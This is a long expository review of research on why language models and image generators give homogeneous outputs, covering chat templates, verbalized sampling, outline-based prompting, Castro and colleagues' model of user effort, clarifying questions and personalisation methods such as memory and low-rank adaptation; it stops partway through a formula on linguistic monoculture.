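A chatbot's software wraps each request in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five small open models with and without the template, at the same sampling settings. Asking 1,024 times for random news produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but also sport, health and politics without it. In all three story-writing tasks, every model's output was more varied without the template. For Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between completions of short everyday stories, from 0.19 to 0.38.

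To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues removed it in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones made little difference. Removing the markers but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored some variety, and sending only the request restored the most. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that "Sure! Happy to help." was enough to make base models converge. Any text that signals an assistant seems to bring back the answers the assistant usually gives.

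In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and measured its diversity and ability. The first two columns show embedding distances for two kinds of story, and the last two show scores on tests of school mathematics and instruction following.

| Format | Everyday stories | Stories from writing prompts | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 0.365 | 0.425 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
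| Random choice of chat templates | 0.367 | 0.430 | 43.9% | 53.4% |
| No template | 0.474 | 0.551 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Trained and used without a template | 0.398 | 0.526 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

Mixing templates barely increased variety, probably because they all divide the text into a user's turn and an assistant's turn. Removing the template did increase it, but the model then did worse at mathematics than the base model, which scored 26.2%. The diversity scores also counted stories of any quality, so some of the gain may come from stories that ignored the request.

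The last row suggests that quality fell because the model had learned to expect a template, and that a model trained without one can produce varied and competent output. Only a developer can train a model that way, and people who use a chatbot through its website can't remove the template.

The template also makes other ways of increasing variety less effective. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature added much less variety when the template was present. Asking a Llama model to be creative increased the distance between its story endings only from 0.198 to 0.226, while removing the template increased it to 0.356. For book recommendations, the same instruction reduced variety, lowering the entropy of the titles from 2.15 to 0.95.

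### Asking for several answers at once

When someone sends the same request many times, the model writes each answer without access to the others, so it can give the same one every time. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method that divides up the possible answers before sampling, give the example of a model that plays "rock" in 99 out of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. When someone asks for a list instead, the model has its earlier answers in context, and repeating one would be a poor response to the request, so even the most typical list of five jokes about coffee contains five different jokes.

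Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, asks for probabilities as well:

1. Ask the model for five responses to the request, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell it to sample from the full distribution or, for more unusual answers, to give only responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
3. Choose one response, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities, or keep all five.
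4. Repeat the call if more answers are needed, because quality drops when a single list gets too long.

To explain why this should help, Zhang, Yu and colleagues imagine a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely reply. The model tells the same joke every time it is asked for one. If asked for five, it always gives the same list, but choosing from the list at random gives each joke a one-in-five chance. If also asked for probabilities, it returns a weighted list, which can approximate how common each kind of answer was in pretraining. They tested this by having Claude 4 Sonnet list the US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten runs, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in the RedPajama corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

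However, the model writes these probabilities as text, and they can be wrong. Any one 200-word story has a tiny chance of appearing, so a figure of 0.08 can at best describe a type of story. Accurate weights can also be unhelpful. If the model correctly gave the river 50%, choosing in proportion to the weights would give half the users a river, so equal chances are better for brainstorming. Weights are useful for simulating a population. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues simulated people deciding how much to give to charity, verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the real one.

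For creative writing, they collected 30 outputs per request and found that verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests on an embedding measure. In one case, a model had to continue a story that began "Without a goodbye". Three answers to single requests were all about a woman named Elara who vanishes from her home. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

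| Task | Single requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the gain for poems and stories came only when the model also stated probabilities. Verbalized sampling can't recover all the diversity that training removed. The base version of Tulu 3 70B scored 45.4% for the diversity of its poems. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with single requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

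On average, an AI judge rated the poems about as highly as those from other methods, but smaller models lost more quality, perhaps because writing five answers with probabilities in a fixed format is a harder task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, and their quality improved when they reasoned first or continued with another batch. On 40 factual questions with many right answers, nearly all the responses remained correct. Raising the temperature as well gave an even better trade-off between diversity and quality.

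Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports the share of valid answers that models found to simple questions in up to 100 attempts. GPT-4o found 92.8% when given a plain request for all the answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model found 92.4% and 89.3% respectively. The original prompt goes in the system message, which sets a model's general instructions. GPT-4o found only 76.3% when the plain list request was placed there too, so asking for probabilities did not cause its lower score.

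Zhang, Xin and Zhong counted how many of 20 answers were distinct on *NoveltyBench*. With verbalized sampling, the count fell from 15.3 to 9.8 for GPT-5-mini, from 17.9 to 11.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.5 to 9.7 for Mistral Large 3, and it stayed at 11.0 for the small model Qwen3-4B. A plausible explanation is that the answers within each list differ, but the next call returns much the same list. The models' answers to single requests were also fairly varied already, so asking for a list could add less variety.

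### Where the variation enters

The repeated lists suggest that it matters where the variation comes from. Zhang, Xin and Zhong write each output as

yᵢ = G(x, zᵢ)

where x is the request and zᵢ is whatever else the model receives for that particular output. They sort methods by what zᵢ contains:

- **Nothing.** The model gets the same prompt every time, so only the random choice of tokens can make outputs differ. Temperature, truncation and verbalized sampling all belong here.
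- **Something unrelated to the answer.** In a method called String Seed of Thought, the model first writes a random string and then uses it as a seed for its answer.
- **A specification.** The model gets a short outline that sets such things as the perspective, tone and focus.

They built two methods of the last type. In Diverse Outline, the model produces 20 outlines in one call, each with four to six keywords, and no two outlines may share more than one keyword. The model then writes one answer per outline. In Keyword, the model lists four dimensions along which answers could vary and eight values for each. A program then picks combinations that differ in as many dimensions as possible.

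To measure how much of the added variety reaches the answers, Zhang, Xin and Zhong define a transmission score:

T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X)

The score is the fraction of the added material's entropy that shows up in the outputs. A score of 0 means that the model ignored the material, and a score of 1 means that a reader could work out the material completely from the answer. For everyday requests to Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.003 for random strings, 0.46 for Keyword and 0.55 for Diverse Outline. The random strings differed, but nothing in them would lead the model to write a comedy for one and a tragedy for another.

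The next table gives the results for short stories. An AI judge, GPT-5.3-Chat, rated diversity and quality out of 10.

| Method | GPT-5-mini: diversity | GPT-5-mini: quality | Qwen3-4B: diversity | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 4.96 | 8.59 | 1.89 | 7.10 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.69 | 8.71 | 2.06 | 6.88 |
| Random string | 3.55 | 8.17 | 2.12 | 6.56 |
| Keyword | 6.16 | 8.86 | 5.74 | 8.19 |
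| Diverse Outline | 8.71 | 8.73 | 6.51 | 8.04 |

Outlines made the stories much more varied without lowering their quality, and they helped the small model at least as much as the large one. But the judge's assessments may partly reflect tone and format, which the outlines change directly. On *NoveltyBench*'s stricter count of distinct answers, Diverse Outline raised GPT-5-mini's count only from 15.3 to 16.8 out of 20, and Qwen3-4B's from 11.0 to 13.9. The method looks more useful for stories and arguments than for requests with short answers.

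The outlines add variety only if they differ from one another. When Zhang, Xin and Zhong kept one outline fixed, the outputs became more predictable than answers to a plain request. As they made the Keyword specifications share values on more dimensions, the outputs became less diverse. A company that adds one detailed house style to every user's request would therefore make the outputs more alike.

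### Producing a long run of ideas

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that GPT-4's ideas for new products were less diverse than those of groups of people, but that the right prompt could make them substantially more diverse. Not every prompt helped. Telling the model to think like Steve Jobs reduced the average similarity between ideas from 0.377 to 0.368, while giving it creativity tools from the *Harvard Business Review* raised it to 0.387.

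In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had three much newer models produce pools of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for an object. The method that used the least compute added one instruction, to make the response stand out from others that the same task might produce. A planning method first asked the model for five broad directions, then for 30 ideas in each. The rewriting methods, which used the most compute, had the model write all 150 ideas, then rewrite each one with its first version in view, sometimes next to one or two other ideas from the pool. The planning and rewriting methods also included an instruction to be different. The table gives each method's increase in average embedding distance over plain requests.

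| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stand out" instruction | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.1 times as many |
| Five planned directions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.6 times as many |
| Best rewriting method with other ideas in view | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.7 times as many |

Planning matched or beat rewriting with less than half the tokens. Rewriting uses more because the model has to write the first drafts, read them again, and write second drafts. Ibrahim and colleagues also grouped the ideas by content and measured how evenly each pool covered the groups. With planned directions, seven or eight ideas covered the groups as evenly as 150 ideas from plain requests. With the "stand out" instruction alone, it took about 18 ideas.

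Rewriting's one advantage is that it left fewer near-duplicates, so it may be worth the extra computation when every idea has to differ from its closest neighbour. When every rewriting call showed the same three examples to avoid, the pool covered the groups much less evenly, and it took nearly 24 ideas to match the plain pool. The model probably avoided those examples by moving to the same next most obvious ideas.

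Automatic quality scores did not fall, and the "stand out" instruction raised them by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. The slogan score rewarded phrases that other slogans didn't use, which is close to measuring diversity a second time, but the main pattern held when an AI judge replaced that score. Ibrahim and colleagues did not have people rate the quality of the ideas, and they tested only one number of directions.

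It makes sense to plan the answers in one call and write each in a separate call, because GPT-4o's answers lost less quality in Jain and colleagues' experiments when it wrote them one at a time. A short plan keeps the answers distinct and lets the model use a whole reply for each. But all these methods except the "stand out" instruction are wasteful for someone who wants only one answer. Verbalized sampling with five candidates uses roughly five times as many output tokens as a single request, and the user discards most of them.

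### When everyone gets the same list

The experiments on outlines and planned directions measured variety within one pool, so they can't show whether two people would get different pools. There is good reason to doubt that they would. Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain that a fully collapsed model gives everyone the same list. A planning call also goes to a model that produces some ideas more often than others, so it may propose the same five directions to each user. If most people then take the first suggestion, asking for five will hardly change the variation between users.

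According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, existing methods for increasing diversity either start to repeat themselves long before a user has finished searching or offer the same type of "creativity" to everyone who asks a similar question. The paper proposes a decoding method that keeps producing conceptually new results for as long as the user wants, without needing access to the model's internals.

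A company that runs a chatbot could also make the random choice outside the model, using ordinary software to draw a combination of Keyword's values for each user. Four dimensions with eight values each give 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations, so any two users would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting the same one. Zhang, Xin and Zhong used their combinations to vary a single pool, so this use is untested, and some combinations would suit a given request badly. The draw would also not depend on what the user wants, so someone who hoped for a quiet elegy could get a satire.

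## How specific user input changes the result

Someone who wants a quiet elegy can say so, which gives the AI information that random sampling cannot provide. But this takes effort, and many people settle for the default output. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model this choice mathematically in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, and have since revised their model. In their model, people's outputs become more alike even though the AI is unbiased and every user makes a sensible decision.

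### What users bother to say

The model represents a preference, such as how formal someone likes their emails to be, as a single number, θ. Preferences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The AI's initial belief about any new user is exactly this distribution, as if it had trained on perfectly representative data. Every output is competent, so outputs differ only in how well they suit the user.

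The user sends a signal s, which equals θ plus random noise with variance σ_U². The signal stands for the whole interaction, including the prompt, any follow-ups and any edits, and more effort makes it less noisy. The AI then returns its best estimate of what the user wants:

output = (1 − w) × s + w × μ, where w = σ_U² / (σ² + σ_U²)

The AI gives the population mean, μ, a weight of w. If the user says nothing about their preference, w is 1 and the output is μ, the default. The more precisely the user states their preference, the closer w gets to 0.

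Users choose how much to say by minimising

loss = expected (output − θ)² + λ × I, where I = −½ ln w

The first term is the mismatch between what users get and what they want. I is the amount of information they share, in nats, and λ is the interaction cost. Users can also do the task without AI, which gives them exactly what they want at a fixed cost.

These choices sort people into up to three groups. People near the mean accept the default. People further from it tell the AI about their preference, sharing more the more unusual they are. The most unusual people may stop using the AI because explaining themselves takes more effort than doing the task alone.

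Castro and colleagues prove that a person's expected output is never further from the population mean than their preference is, and that it is strictly closer for almost everyone who uses the AI. The AI gives some weight to the mean because the user's input is a noisy signal of their preference, and removing all the noise would take infinite information. Theorem 1 shows that if everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less across the population than preferences do. The variance of outputs falls further as the interaction cost rises, and approaches the variance of preferences as the cost approaches zero.

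This result does not depend on typicality bias, missing data or faulty sampling, and it arises even though users know in advance how the AI will respond. A company could therefore fix every problem with its training and still see people's work converge, because many users would rationally accept an output that is close enough to what they want.

### A worked example

Suppose the population has mean 0 and variance 1, and everyone uses the AI. The mismatch has two parts: w(1 − w) from noise in the signal and w²θ² from the pull towards the mean. The loss is therefore

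L(w) = w(1 − w) + w²θ² − (λ/2) ln w

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 2w gives

4(θ² − 1)w² + 2w − λ = 0

and the solution that can minimise the loss is

w = λ / (1 + √(1 + 4λ(θ² − 1)))

The user compares the loss at this w with θ², the loss from accepting the default. If sharing information is worthwhile, the expected output is (1 − w)θ.

With an interaction cost of 1, the squared term disappears for a user at 1, so w is 0.5 and the expected output is 0.5. This user's loss is 0.85, compared with 1 for the default. For a user at 2, w = 1/(1 + √13), or about 0.217, and the expected output is about 1.57. For a user at 0.5, the number under the square root is −2, so the equation has no solution. The interaction cost of giving any information would exceed the benefit to this user, so they take the default.

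At a cost of 0.25, the square root simplifies to θ, and w = 0.25/(1 + θ). So w is 0.125 for the user at 1 and about 0.083 for the user at 2. The user at 0.5 could now get an expected output of 0.42, but their loss would be 0.37, compared with only 0.25 if they accepted the default.

| Preference | Expected output at cost 1 | Expected output at cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
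| 2 | 1.57 | 1.83 |

Cutting the interaction cost by three quarters helps the two more unusual users a good deal, but the mildly unusual one still gets the default. The distance from the mean at which people start to share information falls only from about 0.87 to 0.61. In a normally distributed population, the share of people who get identical outputs would fall from 61% to 46%.

People who only just accept the default see their outputs change most. At a cost of 1, someone at 0.86 has a squared mismatch of 0.74, compared with an expected 0.50 for the user at 1 and 0.36 for the user at 2. The person at 0.86 chose this result, so a company that waits for complaints may never learn about the mismatch.

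Making the AI easier to instruct can also reduce variety in one respect. Suppose people can do the task alone at a cost of 1. When the interaction cost is 1, the user at 2 would lose 1.12 by using the AI, so they work alone and produce 2. When the interaction cost falls to 0.25, they would lose only 0.41 with the AI, so they start using it and their expected output moves inward to 1.83.

Castro and colleagues also consider an AI whose starting belief is wrong. If the belief is too narrow, perhaps because filters removed unusual material, people with unusual preferences bear nearly all the loss. If it is off-centre, everyone who accepts the default gets the full error. When everyone uses the AI, average loss in their examples is lowest if the belief is somewhat wider than the real population, which supports giving unusual material extra weight in training. They also find that when outputs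 become training data for the next AI, making the AI easier to interact with can slow the loss of variety.

The theorems follow from the paper's assumptions, and the paper does not test them on people. Real preferences have many dimensions, and people often don't know what they want until they see it. The model also assumes that the AI always returns its single best guess. Castro and colleagues expect that if the AI instead sampled from the preferences a user might plausibly have, outputs would vary more but fit worse, and some homogenisation would remain.

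### Three prompts for the same essays

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a request affects how much variety is lost. GPT-5-mini revised each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College under three prompts. The vague prompt asked it to improve the essay. The structural prompt asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals and more coherent paragraphs, while keeping the student's perspective. The third prompt let the model rewrite the essay "in your own way". GPT-5-mini also wrote 1,375 essays without any student text.

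GPT-5 scored every essay three times. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Quality is out of 6 and the other scores are out of 5.

| Essays | Argument depth | Range of perspectives | Cohesion | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.13 (0.27) | 1.62 (0.51) | 2.64 (0.47) | 2.69 (0.47) |
| AI only | 3.37 (0.35) | 2.51 (0.58) | 4.11 (0.30) | 4.34 (0.41) |
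| Vague prompt | 3.04 (0.20) | 1.97 (0.58) | 4.09 (0.22) | 4.55 (0.44) |
| Structural prompt | 3.36 (0.37) | 3.43 (0.52) | 3.99 (0.26) | 4.23 (0.35) |
| Free rewrite | 3.05 (0.19) | 2.07 (0.62) | 4.15 (0.26) | 4.74 (0.38) |

The variance in cohesion, meaning how well sentences and paragraphs connect, fell by 68% to 78% under every prompt. When Inoshita and colleagues divided the essays into three groups by their original cohesion, the group averages were 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49. After the vague prompt, they were 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12. Few teachers would object to this loss of variety, because the essays became better connected.

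The variance in argument depth fell by about half with the vague prompt and the free rewrite, but rose by 89% with the structural prompt. These changes went in the same direction for both essay topics. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific prompt can make essays more diverse instead of more alike.

Differences between the students may not have caused the extra spread. The structural prompt was the same for every essay and contained nothing about any particular student. The essays the model wrote without student text had almost the same average depth and spread (3.37 and 0.35) as those it revised under the structural prompt (3.36 and 0.37), so the model may have produced this much variation by itself. Having the model revise each essay several times would separate random variation between revisions from lasting differences between students.

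The scoring scale could also have created some of the spread. GPT-5 scored the essays using a description of each point on the scale. If it mostly gave whole numbers, an average of 3.04 with a small standard deviation means nearly every essay got a 3, while an average of 3.36 requires a mixture of 3s and 4s, which has more variance. The structural prompt may therefore have done little more than move the typical essay to somewhere between two marks.

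A depth score also doesn't measure what an essay argues. The structural prompt doubled the average score for range of perspectives, but the revised essays could all have gained the same counterargument. The quality scores may also be unreliable, because one OpenAI model graded another's writing. No students took part in the revision, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people choose their own prompts and reject some of the changes.

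### Detail and information about the user

The structural prompt was detailed but had little input specificity, meaning information about what one user wants that other users do not. Suppose thirty students ask a chatbot for an essay on the Electoral College, and all paste in the same 300-word instructions from their teacher. The model then has no information that distinguishes one student from another. A student who adds that her grandmother served as an elector in Ohio provides such information in about a dozen words. In Castro and colleagues' terms, the shared instructions leave w at 1 however long they are.

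The length of a prompt is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the user. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared laypeople, professional artists and GPT-4o at writing prompts for an image generator. GPT-4o, which was instructed to use its word allowance, wrote 201 characters on average, against 103 for the laypeople and 116 for the artists. Even so, a close reading of the prompts and images suggests that the people used more varied strategies than GPT-4o.

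Software can also add detail that the user never supplied. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment with the image generator DALL-E 3, whose developer interface used GPT-4 to rewrite each prompt by default. The rewritten prompt may be long and vivid, but the additions come from GPT-4's tendencies and contain no new information about the user.

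Long prompts can even reduce variety. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that as prompts became longer and more complex, images generated from the same prompt with different random seeds became much more alike, although they still matched the prompt. This measures variation within one user's results. If thirty people each write a different long prompt, each person's images may resemble one another while the thirty sets differ more than they would with short prompts. A company that wants to preserve variety should therefore encourage users to describe what is particular to them.

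### When the prompt leaves something out

When a prompt left out a detail that mattered, image generators from 2024 mostly filled it in the same way on each attempt, instead of reflecting the range of things people might mean. *GRADE* (2024) counted an attribute as a default when at least 80% of a model's images showed the same value for it. With a single prompt, each of the 12 models tested had at least one default in 87% to 97% of cases.

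Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found something similar in programming, where tests can show which interpretation a model's code follows. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 short Python tasks and on versions of them with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. They collected ten programs per task and checked whether all ten behaved identically on the test inputs.

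Programs for the vaguer descriptions varied more on average. But for 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. For 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten agreed on the wrong interpretation, compared with about 10% to 11% of the originals. One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude always returned the largest number, whole or decimal, while the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

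"Wrong" here means different from what the author intended. If a description is truly ambiguous, another programmer might have preferred the model's interpretation. This is a problem for users with different intentions, because they all receive the same program, and its consistency gives them no hint that the description was incomplete. Drawing more samples helps, but slowly. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks, going from five samples to 25 reduced the share with only one, wrong interpretation from 19.6% to 8.5%, at five times the cost.

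Making the descriptions vague lowered Claude's success rate on a single attempt by 36 to 67 percentage points on the short programming tasks, but by only 5 and 2 points on two other sets of programming tasks. The descriptions in those two sets include sample inputs with the correct outputs, which partly make up for the missing words. The sets also differ in difficulty and in how researchers altered them, so the examples may not explain the whole gap.

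### When people write their own prompts

Inoshita and colleagues fixed the prompts, whereas Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people write their own. In one randomised trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera from a list of its features. Half of each group had access to a chatbot, which they had to use at least once. The chatbot in the story trial ran on GPT-5 mini. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality.

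Most participants who had the chatbot asked it for a complete draft (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial). The chatbot's first drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But few people submitted a draft unchanged. Averaged over the embedding measures, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted with the chatbot's help. Those final texts still varied less than the texts of people working alone, and the difference was significant in 19 of 28 comparisons.

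In the pitch trial, rewarding originality made chatbot users' pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. Most measures also showed more variety in the story trial, but the differences were not statistically significant. Technical quality was somewhat lower when originality was rewarded. Comparisons between texts of similar quality suggest that weaker writing doesn't explain all of the added variety.

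Better prompting doesn't seem to explain the added variety either. In the story trial, people with the originality reward spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. In the pitch trial, people with that reward put barely any more effort into prompting, but their pitches were clearly more varied. They also kept less of the chatbot's wording. A typical pitch took 67% of its three-word sequences from the chatbot under the originality reward, compared with 87% under the quality reward. Jo and Raghavan infer that much of the recovered variety came from people's own edits.

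This inference is plausible, but the trials didn't randomly assign people to edit more. Those who kept little of the chatbot's text may have started with stronger ideas. In the story trial, everyone also had up to five minutes to plan without AI, a step that people who open a chatbot first skip. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text, so familiarity alone probably won't solve the problem.

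Castro and colleagues' model treats editing as another way of sending a signal, but the trials suggest that it differs in practice from describing a change. A user who edits a sentence gets exactly those words, while a user who describes the change depends on how the AI interprets the description. For a short text, typing the sentence may also be quicker than explaining what is wrong with it. The model's prediction that people who care more will share more fits the longer prompts in the story trial. It fits less well with the reward, because standing out from other people isn't the same as getting what you want.

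The result also depends on which part of the work the user supplies. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied people writing and explaining metaphors. AI polishing left the ideas diverse but pushed the wording towards a common style. The paper recommends that people generate the ideas, in their native language where possible, and use AI to refine the expression. Language models imitating the writers were no substitute for the writers' own input, since every simulated group writing in English was less varied than every human group.

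### Drawing out what users want

A product can make it easier for users to give specific input by asking questions. The most useful questions divide users fairly evenly and have answers that lead to different outputs. A yes-or-no question supplies one bit of information if half of users say yes, but only about 0.47 bits if 90% do. Two such questions can sort people into at most four groups, so a short form with fixed options will leave many users sharing an output. A free-text box avoids that limit but takes more effort to fill in.

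*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an image generator that chooses which questions to ask the user. It keeps a graph of the objects, attributes and layout it expects the user to want. It asks about whatever it is most uncertain of, avoids asking for information it already has, and updates the graph with the answers. Users can also correct the graph directly, so they don't have to answer questions about errors they can already see.

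The weakness of this approach is that a model's sampled programs may all behave the same way and still be wrong. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only if its sampled programs behaved differently, and another language model answered based on the intended program. On the ambiguous tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after several, still far below the 75.8% on the original descriptions. In 23% of the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini chose a wrong program without asking anything.

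A designer could get around this by choosing questions from a human reference set. If people's own answers to a request differ mainly in tone, the product should ask about tone, even if the model always writes in the same one. Its questions would then cover differences between users as well as the model's own uncertainty. This suggestion is untested. Models can also try to discover preferences through ordinary conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that they generally can, but that their success varies considerably with the task. A language model also played the user in that benchmark, and this simulated user may have been more patient than a real one.

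Questions also change how people treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying earbuds. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and matched its answer to their replies. For the others, the researchers picked the unstated preferences at random. In both groups, two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the stated requirements, for example by scheduling a lock's installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

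| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with a mistake accepted | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the chatbot understood them better. They also accepted more of the chatbot's answers, which is partly reasonable because those answers did suit them better. But they accepted more mistakes too, especially in the part of the answer that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake in that part and 43% of the answers with a mistake elsewhere.

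Zheng and colleagues measured missed errors, not variety, but the same behaviour could reduce variety. Someone who has chosen between a warm and a formal tone may feel that the text is theirs and accept the default plot, structure and imagery without reviewing them. A product could reduce this risk by listing the default choices next to controls for changing them.

Seeing a few different outputs can help people who can't yet describe what they want. In *POET* (2025), people prompted an image generator for pictures such as an advertisement for a coffee machine. When the images varied in ways they liked, they immediately thought of further requirements. One participant liked seeing customers of different ages, and then wanted the machine shown in different places and uses too. These participants worked out some of their preferences by looking at the images, whereas Castro and colleagues assume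 that people know their preferences from the start. The options still need to differ between users, as with lists of suggestions.

Users can also provide samples of their own writing. A paragraph they have written contains their rhythm and vocabulary, which few people could describe in a prompt, and pasting it takes seconds. If a product stores these samples, users don't have to paste them again.

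Giving users separate controls for the features they want to vary can work better than having them rewrite the prompt. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) reports a study of a tool that lets users choose which attributes of an image set to vary. The original images scored 0.35 for diversity, compared with 0.45 when users changed only the prompt and 0.65 when they used the tool. Users went through about as many rounds with the tool as with prompts. The score measures diversity within one person's set, so it doesn't show whether different people's sets also became less alike.

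Editing tools work best when people can change one part and keep the rest. Users of an image-variation tool in *T-DIG* (2026) complained that they had to keep a whole image or none of it. One wanted to preserve the position of a person or object, and another wanted to remove some cartoon animals from an otherwise good picture. With one of the image models, visual flaws built up over repeated edits until the pictures were unusable. *T-DIG* suggests limiting the number of successive edits, or generating a fresh image from the revised prompt after several edits.

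## Personalising the model to each user

Few people will paste a writing sample into a chatbot for every request. Personalisation stores information about a user and either adds it to each request automatically or uses it to adjust the model. The user makes the effort of providing this information once, or not at all if the product learns from their normal use.

A small extension of Castro and colleagues' model shows how much stored information could matter. If a product keeps n signals about the same preference, each with independent noise, the weight w that the AI gives to the population average falls to

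w = σ_U² / (nσ² + σ_U²)

where σ² is the variance of people's preferences and σ_U² is the noise variance of one signal. Suppose σ² is 1 and σ_U² is 4. With one stored signal, w is 0.8, so two users' expected outputs differ by only 20% as much as their preferences do. Five signals raise this to 56%, and twenty to 83%. This is the ideal case, in which the AI combines the signals perfectly and the user's taste doesn't change.

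### What a product can store

The simplest method is custom instructions, a short text that the user writes once and the product attaches to every request. Memory takes less effort for the user. As *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it, software extracts facts and preferences from past conversations, then finds the ones that seem relevant to a new request and puts them in the prompt.

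A product can also search the user's own documents and add the closest matches to the prompt. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) gives prompt templates for this. One of them, for writing a news headline, includes records from the user's history. The templates can also include a preference profile, here a written summary of what the user likes. A profile can also be a list of numbers that software learns from the user's choices.

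A user-specific reward model predicts how one person would rate an answer. The product can generate several answers and show the one with the highest predicted rating. In Slocum and colleagues' example, where preferences split 80–20, a single reward model gives practically everyone the majority's choice. With separate reward models, the 20% would get the answer they prefer. Each user would still see only one kind of answer, but the answers shown across all users would again split 80–20. This works only if the generated answers include the ones users prefer. If every candidate metaphor is a river, a user who would prefer a candle can't get it.

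The last method changes the model itself. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a table of numbers, W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, which training fits to one user's text:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one large model and a small add-on for each user.

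| Method | What it needs | Differences between users it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | A few sentences from the user | Preferences people can put into words |
| Memory | Past conversations | Facts, interests and stated likes |
| Retrieval of past writing | An archive of the user's texts | Vocabulary, structure and recurring subjects |
| Preference profile | Choices, ratings or past texts | Tastes on whatever the profile records |
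| User-specific reward model | Many comparisons between answers | Which of the available answers each user gets |
| Small model update | A large body of the user's own text | Habits of style that people can't describe |

Companies adopted the cheaper methods first. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 and memory in 2024. The image generator Midjourney introduced a preference profile in 2024, which it learns from the user's choices between pairs of images. By 2025, Anthropic's Claude had settings for tone, voice and formality, according to Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*

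Settings like these restore little variety if everyone picks from the same few options. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI tools for writing email in *PersonaMail* and found that most offer preset tones such as "professional" or "friendly". Most also have no way to save an approach that worked. MailMaestro, the main exception, stores templates and shortcuts for recurring text, but not the tone or framing that made an earlier email effective.

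### How much variety could return

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens when people keep writing with a shared or a personalised AI. They represent a style by how often a writer uses each of a set of features, such as particular words and sentence structures. Author i has a preferred style, rᵢ, and the AI writes in style qᵢ. With repeated use, the author's actual style, pᵢ, settles at

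pᵢ = (1 − c)rᵢ + c qᵢ

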